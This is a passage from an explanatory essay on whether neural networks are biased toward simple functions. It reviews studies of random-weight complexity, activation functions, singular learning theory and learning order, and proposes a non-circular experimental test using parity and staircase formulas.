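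Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. Their learner picks weights uniformly from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit n training examples. Suppose the network has width W and depth D, and a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the target. Then the error is probably at most about

wdWD / n

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A large network can imitate a small one in an enormous number of ways, because many of its spare weights can vary without much effect. Settings that imitate the small network therefore take up far more of the weight space than settings that fit the examples but generalise badly.

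For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about nine million weights. But the bound grows with W, so for a fixed number of examples it exceeds 1 when the network is wide enough, and then it guarantees nothing. It is therefore compatible with Alexander and colleagues' proof that very wide networks fail. That proof in any case concerns other kinds of units, such as linear and tanh.

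### Weakening the bias

If simplicity bias explains why networks generalise, weakening it should make them generalise worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this with ten-layer tanh networks by increasing σ, the standard deviation of the random weights, from 1 to 8. As σ rises, the bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity weakens, and the networks pass from an ordered regime to a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

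The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 made many more errors than those with σ = 1. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly.

Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but a random network was still nearly always complex because the number of functions grows so quickly with complexity. At σ = 1, the probability of each function fell with complexity roughly as fast as the number of functions grew, so random networks were spread fairly evenly across levels of complexity.

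Changing σ also changes the point from which SGD starts, which could affect training in other ways. Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore checked whether they could predict the complexity of trained networks from random ones. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about 1 in 850 for an error rate of 10% and 64 examples. At each level of complexity, they calculated this probability for the most accurate functions they had found and multiplied it by the share of random networks at that level. The result closely matched the complexities that SGD produced, for three targets and both values of σ. This is stronger evidence than the difference in accuracy alone, because the prediction doesn't use the trained networks.

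They found a similar pattern with photographs and handwritten digits. Raising σ or adding layers increased the error on new images, and random networks with larger σ had higher critical sample ratios.

### The targets must be simple too

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the target functions are simple, so any explanation of generalisation also needs a premise about the targets. If all 2⁶⁴ ways of labelling the 64 unseen inputs were equally likely to be correct, every learner would mislabel half of those inputs on average, whatever its bias.

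The targets also have to be simple in the same sense as the functions the network is biased towards. For example, a bias towards functions that rarely change when one input bit flips would not help a network learn parity, even though a short program can compute it.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues could check this premise for the seven-bit functions because they chose the targets and calculated their complexity. They could say only that datasets of photographs "are thought to be relatively simple". But they found that randomising 25% or 50% of the labels of handwritten digits reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased networks, as one would expect if the original labels followed a fairly simple rule.

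They also suggest the reverse inference, that because neural networks succeed on many scientific problems, the data in those problems can't be too complex. This inference is reasonable if the bias has been established independently. But someone who infers from the networks' success that the data are simple can't then use that simplicity to explain the success.

### Architectures that prefer complex functions

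Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that some architectures don't favour simple functions. They gave networks random weights, calculated their outputs on a regular grid of inputs, and measured complexity by frequency, polynomial degree and compressibility. The three measures correlated closely across these networks, which supports Paren's guess that such measures usually agree, at least for random networks with few inputs.

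Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units became much more complex as their weights grew or they gained layers. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10 without changing the function's shape, whereas the same change turns tanh into something close to a sudden step. The width of the networks didn't affect their complexity. Residual connections and layer normalisation, both common in modern networks, kept complexity low, while gating, in which units multiply one another's outputs, raised it.

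Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues also built a network whose adjustable weights are the strengths and phases of waves of different frequencies. With random weights, it gives every frequency equal importance, so its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it generalises so badly that they call it practically useless. Guess and check doesn't generalise with it either. So neither method is enough to generalise well without a suitable architecture.

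The preferred complexity also affected trained networks. In one task, the network received a list of whole numbers and answered a yes-or-no question about the remainder when their sum was divided by a fixed number. The smaller that number, the more often the answer alternates as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the slowest-alternating of three versions, but on the other two they fitted the training data and failed on new examples. Some networks with other units learned all three once the researchers tuned a multiplier that raises the preferred complexity, and the faster-alternating versions needed a larger multiplier.

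One experiment tested whether a network ends at a complex function only because it started at one. Gradient descent started from a complex function in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and the trained network did not end up complex. This suggests that the architecture influences both the starting function and the final one.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for better architectures instead of choosing them by hand. They let the shape of the activation function vary freely, trained a network with it, and adjusted the shape to improve accuracy on examples held out from training. They measured complexity only afterwards, so the search did not directly favour complex functions.

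The search improved image classification only slightly, and when it started from a ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant that engineers already use. When the same networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing one of ten classes, those with learned units were clearly more accurate and computed more complex functions. The learned units also closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, and made networks learn one modular addition task about ten times faster.

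Complexity did not fully explain the results, since networks with ReLUs and networks with learned units differed in accuracy on photographs of house numbers even at the same level of complexity. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. The choice of learned units affected whether the network relied more on the digit or the photograph, but with enough training it came to rely mainly on the digit in either case. Which feature the network relies on therefore depends on both its architecture and the course of training.

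These results rule out the claim that neural networks in general are biased toward simple functions, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that ReLU networks and some other popular designs are. Teney, Jiang and colleagues suggest that researchers arrived at those designs by trial and error, largely on image tasks, where a bias toward simple functions happens to work well.

### When "simple" means "occupies much of weight space"

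The evidence from random weights avoids circularity only if simplicity is defined independently. If "simple" means "occupying a large volume of weight space", then random networks favour simple functions by definition. Under this definition, even the network that produces white noise would have a simplicity bias, towards whichever noise patterns it produced most often. Carlsmith objects to a similarly trivial notion of simplicity, which uses prior probability instead of volume.

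Volume also depends on how the weights enter the formula. For example, a model might draw a straight line through the origin with slope u³, where u is a random number between −1 and 1. The slope falls within 0.001 of zero 10% of the time and within 0.001 of one half about 0.05% of the time, so by volume the flat line is much simpler. If the slope is ½ + u³ instead, the two percentages swap and the sloping line is simpler, even though the two lines are the same as before.

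Joar Skalse, who worked on the 2020 comparison of SGD with random sampling, makes a similar objection to singular learning theory in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The theory treats training as Bayesian updating over the weights. It assigns each solution a learning coefficient, which is lower when the weights can vary in more ways without changing the function. As data grows, solutions with low coefficients dominate. Some writers say this is why neural networks obey Occam's razor.

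Skalse replies with a 15-parameter model that can compute polynomials up to the fourth degree. He arranged the parameters so that the theory favours an intuitively less plausible polynomial over a simpler one. The model meets the theory's assumptions but would generalise badly from little data. He concludes that those assumptions can't explain why neural networks generalise well, because they don't specify which functions the weights represent.

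A defender of the theory answered that the learning coefficient measures how much information it takes to refine nearly correct weights within a given model, and was never meant to measure complexity independently of a model. The defender agreed that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular do well on natural data, although it helps explain how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all. The defender and the critic both expected low coefficients to go with simplicity in real networks, and disagreed mainly about how much the theory achieves without a proof of that link.

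Another commenter pointed out that description length also depends on the choice of machine, and conjectured that learning coefficients in different models might be equivalent in much the way that description lengths on different machines are. The two straight-line models rank the same pair of lines in opposite orders, so any such equivalence would have to exclude contrived models. Skalse also objected that the theory's main theorem concerns unlimited data. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* similarly warns that the theory's approximations can be very inaccurate for large networks with finite data, though the defender reported that they had worked surprisingly well in small experiments.

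Skalse prefers to study the parameter-function map directly, but one respondent pointed out that this approach also has a gap. The bound on P(f) limits the probability of complex functions, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are likely. For example, the two-input neuron never computes "exactly one input is 1", although that rule is short. Ordinary polynomial models also satisfy the bound, yet they often generalise badly. The respondent argued that researchers need to explain why neural networks neglect so few of the useful simple functions.

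### Large volume and early learning

Defining simplicity by volume in weight space differs from defining it by learning order, although the two can agree. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network took longer to train on more complex targets, which tend to occupy less of the weight space. But the number of training steps grew almost in proportion to complexity, whereas the number of random guesses needed to find the target would have grown exponentially.

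*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that the two can also differ, because gradient descent makes whichever improvement is easiest at the moment. Suppose one solution has two separate parts, each of which needs 10 parameters to be right and reduces the loss by itself. A second solution doesn't reduce the loss until 20 parameters are all right. If each parameter has a one-half chance of being right, both solutions occupy about a millionth of the weight space. Guessing the first solution one part at a time takes about 2,000 attempts on average, while guessing the second takes about a million.

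The essay supports this with a network trained on images containing a digit and a pattern, each of which indicated the label. The two cues were about equally complex by the essay's measure, and the network learned both at similar rates. In a second network, trained on modular addition, several redundant parts formed over the course of training. But they often appeared in pairs or triples, which the essay acknowledges is hard to reconcile with a purely greedy search.

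Neither experiment included random sampling, so they don't show that gradient descent favours such piecemeal solutions more than their volume would predict. The theory of leap complexity more strongly supports the part of the argument about learning time, because it also describes gradient descent benefiting from learning a target term by term, which guess and check can't do because it keeps nothing from a failed attempt.

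## What content the claim can keep and what a non-circular test needs

Without the order-based definition, researchers can still make at least five falsifiable claims about learning order. The weakest describes a regularity between runs, and an explanation of generalisation needs the strongest.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The order is stable across random seeds | Fresh runs of the same set-up learn the same functions in different orders |
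| The order carries over to other architectures and optimizers | A new architecture or optimizer reshuffles the order |
| The order agrees with an independent complexity measure | Networks learn functions that score high on the measure before functions that score low |
| Changing complexity alone changes the order | An experimenter makes one function more complex, leaves everything else as it was, and the order stays the same |
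| Functions learned early generalise better | Late-learned functions that fit the training data equally well do better on new data |

Language models provide good evidence for stability. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models with six random seeds each. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities these models gave to the same words correlated at 0.93 or higher, across architectures as well as seeds. All 18 models were trained on the same passages in the same order, but models trained elsewhere on different text went through the same behavioral phases.

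During training, a model's predictions first track how common each word is, then how often it follows the word before it, and later how often it follows longer sequences. Sequence length measures complexity independently of the order of learning, and that order could have been the reverse.

But a five-word sequence can't occur more often than the words in it, so length is tied to frequency. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that those patterns are simple because of nature or the way people collect data. If so, learning order would agree with complexity in natural data, but changing complexity alone would not affect the order.

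How closely models agree on learning order can also depend on what counts as "learned". Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed ten language models on 91 small tasks, such as copying a word or making it plural. When they counted a task as learned at 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. When they instead used a set fraction of each model's own best accuracy, the correlations dropped substantially. They suggest that a weak model can reach a fraction of its low best score early without being able to do the task. That is a sensible reason to prefer a fixed accuracy threshold, but the finding of a shared order then holds only under that definition.

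Some tasks chain others together, such as turning "write" into "writing" and then into capitals, which makes them more complex by construction. In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task emerged no earlier than any of its parts, and in the other 22 it emerged before at least one. The 54 include ties, which must be common because Liu and colleagues checked each model at only about 20 points in training.

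Gradient descent's learning order does not carry over to every optimizer, since Muon reverses it in linear networks. It could still hold across a specified family of optimizers.

Few experiments change complexity alone, but Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) come close in *Complexity Matters*. They trained networks on bit strings in which a core feature always gives the label and a spurious feature usually agrees with it. They adopt an order-based definition, measuring complexity by the time and pattern of learning under gradient-based training, but they varied the number of bits in each parity, which they set beforehand. They then counted the epochs until the network's answers reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, which the definition doesn't guarantee. But a parity's degree, its leap and its number of relevant bits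 are all the same number, so the experiment can't show which of them matters.

The evidence on whether what networks learn first generalises better is mixed. When some training labels are random, the pattern they learn first predicts new images better than the function they end with, but when a shortcut is available, they may learn it first and generalise worse as a result. Learning theory doesn't settle the matter either. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a preference for simple classes of functions, but stresses that their better guarantees are relative to the class, so only prior knowledge can indicate whether the best function in the class is any good.

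### What a test has to control

The experimenter should compute complexity without training a network and write down the measure, and the learning order it predicts, before seeing any result. Biderman and colleagues describe a result that is hard to interpret without such a prediction. Early in training, the protein-structure model OpenFold produces what look like flattened versions of its final predictions, as if it learned the spatial dimensions one after another. This resembles a simplicity bias, but they can't tell which of the several versions of that bias in the literature the pattern supports, and they ask whether anyone could have predicted it.

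The functions being compared should be matched in predictivity, frequency and amplitude, because each can affect the order of learning while complexity stays the same. Rival measures of complexity should also rank the functions differently. Lampinen and colleagues note that their hard feature was harder by several overlapping measures, including the size of the smallest network that can compute it and the amount of data and number of updates needed to learn it. Such a feature is useful for studying difficulty in general, but it can't show which measure predicts the order.

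Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, describe two functions that fit the same training data perfectly and that two measures may rank differently. Each input consists of four numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct answer is x₂x₃ if x₁ is +1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ is −1. In training, x₂ is always +1, so a network could also fit the data with a substitute rule that answers x₃ instead of x₂x₃. As sums of products, the two rules are

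original = ½(x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₃x₄)

substitute = ½(x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₃x₄)

The terms have an average degree of 2.5 in the original and 2 in the substitute, but the original may have the shorter description because it always multiplies two neighbouring inputs and x₁ only selects the pair. On tasks of this kind, the networks tended to follow the low-degree rule. In this example, that rule gives the wrong answer half the time when x₂ is −1.

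The ranking by description length holds only in a language with a short command for "multiply the selected pair". If every symbol has to be spelled out, the substitute is shorter because it leaves out x₂. With functions this small, the experimenter has to choose the language first.

A test also needs several optimizers and architectures, or its result describes only one set-up. Architectures are hard to match for size. Paren didn't match his perceptrons and transformers, because parameters, computation, memory and running time all differ, and no single way of matching them is clearly fair. Repeating the comparison at several sizes is safer.

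A null learner shows what order to expect without the bias, just as the null classifier showed how much agreement to expect from accuracy alone. The experimenter should also state a threshold for counting a feature as "learned" and then vary it. In some of Qiu and colleagues' experiments, networks learned the core and spurious features gradually and at the same time, so which feature came first could depend on the threshold.

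### An illustration: a short formula that is slow to learn

The following design is an illustration and not a published experiment. It adapts two formulas that Abbe and colleagues used to introduce the leap:

P = x₁x₂x₃x₄

S = ½(x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₅x₆x₇ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)

P is a single product, and S is a "staircase" in which each term adds one input. Every example has 32 inputs, 24 of which are irrelevant. Each input is a fair coin toss recorded as +1 or −1. The factor of ½ gives S the same variance as P.

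The network must learn to produce A × P at one of its two outputs and S at the other, where the amplitude A is 1 in the first condition and 4 in the second. Each formula completely determines its own output and applies to every example, so the two formulas have equal predictivity and frequency in both conditions. Their amplitudes are also equal in the first condition, and the second condition changes only A.

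The experimenter can calculate all the measures before training. For description length, suppose the language represents a formula as a list of products, with 5 bits for each input and a fixed number of bits for each multiplier, whatever its value. P contains four inputs, which take 20 bits, and S contains ten, which take 50. Signal strength can be either the covariance between the whole formula and its output or the largest covariance between any single input and that output.

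| Measure | Product P | Staircase S | Prediction at A = 1 | Prediction at A = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 20 bits | 50 bits | Product first | Product first |
| Polynomial degree | 4 | 4 | Tie | Tie |
| Leap complexity | 4 | 1 | Staircase first | Staircase first |
| Signal strength, whole formula | A | 1 | Tie | Product first |
| Signal strength, best single input | 0 | ½ | Staircase first | Staircase first |
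| Learning order | Unknown before training | Unknown before training | None | None |

If the network learned the product first at both amplitudes, that would support description length and count against the leap. If it learned the staircase first at both, description length would fail. If it learned the formulas together at A = 1 and the product first at A = 4, that would support the signal strength of the whole formula. The order-based definition would fit any of these results.

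The theory behind the leap suggests that SGD with fresh examples will learn the staircase well before the product. Ignoring constants, the conjectured number of steps is 32 for the staircase and 32³, or 32,768, for the product. Multiplying the product's output by 4 should speed up its learning, but probably not by the factor of about 1,000 needed to close the gap. The conjecture covers networks with one output, so the experimenter should also train a separate network on each formula.

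"Learned" could mean that the network accounts for 90% of an output's variance on new examples. Each term of S contributes a quarter of its variance, so the network needs all four terms to reach 90%, but only x₅ to reach 20%. The product can't be learned in parts like this. The experimenter should therefore report the order at several thresholds, such as 20%, 50% and 99%.

A suitable null learner could check all 35,960 possible products of four inputs and all 863,040 possible four-term staircases against both outputs, in a single random order. It would be equally likely to find P or S first. Its chance of finding the same one first in 20 out of 20 runs is about 1 in 524,000.

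The experimenter should then repeat the test with Adam and Muon, using both a perceptron and a transformer. Paren avoided plain SGD because it is sensitive to step size and known to do poorly on parities. If SGD hasn't learned the product when the run ends, the experimenter should therefore record the product as "not yet learned" and try other step sizes before drawing conclusions about simplicity.

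This pair of formulas can't distinguish between all the measures. Average degree also ranks the staircase as simpler, at 2.5 against 4 for the product. Extending the staircase to eight terms would raise its average degree to 4.5 but leave its leap at 1, so the two measures would disagree. Removing the term x₅ from the original staircase would reduce every single-input covariance to zero but raise the leap only to 2. The leap would still rank the staircase as simpler, while single-input signal strength would rank the two formulas equally.

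### Predicting when networks change features

Marty and colleagues tested a numerical prediction about which features networks rely on after training. They trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 5 or more. Each image also contained two other cues, the digit's colour and a watermark made of a column of 32 black or white pixels. In one group of images, red digits went with one answer and green with the other, while in a second group the colours were swapped. Each group had its own bank of K random watermarks, so a network could combine watermark and colour to get the answer, but only after learning which watermarks belonged to which group.

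The prediction comes from data compression. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of N images to a person who already has the images. They can send a rule and then correct its errors, which costs

total bits = L + Nℓ

where L is the description length of the rule and ℓ is the average number of bits per label needed for the corrections. A simple rule has a small L, and an accurate one has a small ℓ. The accurate rule becomes cheaper overall when N exceeds

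N* = (L_accurate − L_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_accurate)

For example, suppose a perfect rule for reading digits takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a colour rule. If the colour rule is right 75% of the time, ℓ is 0.81 bits and the switch comes at about 1,230 images. If it is right 90% of the time, ℓ is 0.47 bits and the switch comes at about 2,130. The prediction is that networks will switch features at the same point as this ideal compressor.

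In one scenario, colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, and the digit always did. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on many relied on the digit. In another, the two groups were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. The digit predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, and the watermark and colour together always did. The networks first relied on the digit, but with enough data they switched to the watermark, which could fail as a cue in a new environment.

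Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks. To locate each actual switch, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and found the dataset size at which a different cue began to matter most. The predicted and actual switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal compressor switches all at once.

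The description lengths do come from training networks. To find L for a cue, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other cues and used prequential coding, so L reflects how many examples a network needs to learn the cue. These networks had the same design and optimizer as the ones whose behaviour the researchers were predicting. Both were perceptrons with two hidden layers, trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The researchers acknowledge that the length depends on the learner.

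The result still isn't true by definition, because the number of images a network needs to learn each cue separately doesn't determine which cue it will use when both are present. The cues could interfere with each other. The experiment shows that learning speed on separate cues predicts which one the network will use, but not that the preferred cue is simple in a sense independent of learning. If a network learned a hundred arbitrary watermarks from fewer images than it needed for colour, this method would give the watermarks the shorter description, and the prediction that the network would use them over colour could still be correct.

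The number of watermarks is closer to an independent measure. Listing both banks in full takes 64 × K bits, which is 128 bits when K is 2 and 3,200 when K is 50. So we can predict before any training that larger banks will delay the switch to the watermark. The paper's text makes this prediction and reports that the actual switches followed the predicted ones, although a caption puts the switch earlier for larger banks, apparently by mistake.

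But changing K also changes how often each watermark appears. In a set of 10,000 images, each one appears about 2,500 times when K is 2 and about 100 times when K is 50, so larger banks might delay the switch because each watermark is rarer. A control could keep 50 watermarks in each bank but choose them so that, among three particular pixels, the number of white ones is always even in one bank and odd in the other. Each watermark would be just as rare, and single pixels would reveal almost nothing about the bank, but a one-line rule could replace the list. If description length in an ordinary programming language determines when the switch happens, the switch should come earlier with these watermarks.

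The amount of training is another possible complication. Marty and colleagues used batches of 64 images and stopped training after three epochs without enough improvement. With 640 images, three epochs are only 30 steps, so training could stop during a plateau before the network found a slower feature. They used only one architecture and optimizer because estimating each description length requires training many networks. One could test generality with less compute by using the lengths measured with the perceptron to predict when a convolutional network switches.

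### Whether any measure is free of arbitrary choices

A defender of the order-based definition could object that every alternative also involves arbitrary choices. Description length depends on the choice of language, the count of units on the architecture, and signal strength on the units of measurement. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg reports that many people see the "subjectivity" of choosing a universal machine as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory of prediction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains the usual reply, that predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate. But it argues that computable approximations, the only versions anyone can run, don't provide this universal convergence.

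These choices are arbitrary, as the objection says, but the order-based definition is circular for a different reason. A measure can make a claim testable if it is fixed in advance and its results could contradict the claim. Description length in a stated language meets both conditions.

Biderman and colleagues illustrate the value of such predictions with an orchid from Madagascar that has a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long. In 1862 Darwin predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar, and one was found more than four decades later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses the term predictivism for the general view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone fitted the theory to it.

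A prediction can count as made "in advance" even if the evidence is older than the theory. *State of the field*, a 2013 survey of the philosophical debate, describes a shift from novelty in time to "use-novelty". Evidence is use-novel if the scientist didn't use it to construct the theory. Old training runs can therefore test a new complexity measure, provided that nobody used those runs to choose it.

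Some rankings don't depend much on the choice of language. If an interpreter for each of two languages can be written in the other in at most c bits, both languages rank two functions in the same order whenever the functions' description lengths differ by more than 2c bits in one of them. If c is 100, a 300-bit difference guarantees the same order in both languages, but the order of the product and the staircase, which differ by 30 bits, could reverse. When differences are small, a researcher can name several reasonable languages beforehand and report the result for each.

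Fixing a measure in advance makes the claim testable, but it doesn't ensure that the measure captures simplicity. If someone ranked features alphabetically by name before training and found that networks learned them in that order, the result would be a real discovery, because the prediction could have failed. But it wouldn't show that networks prefer simple functions. That conclusion also requires a reason to call the measure simplicity, such as a link to the length of a rule or the number of parts it needs.
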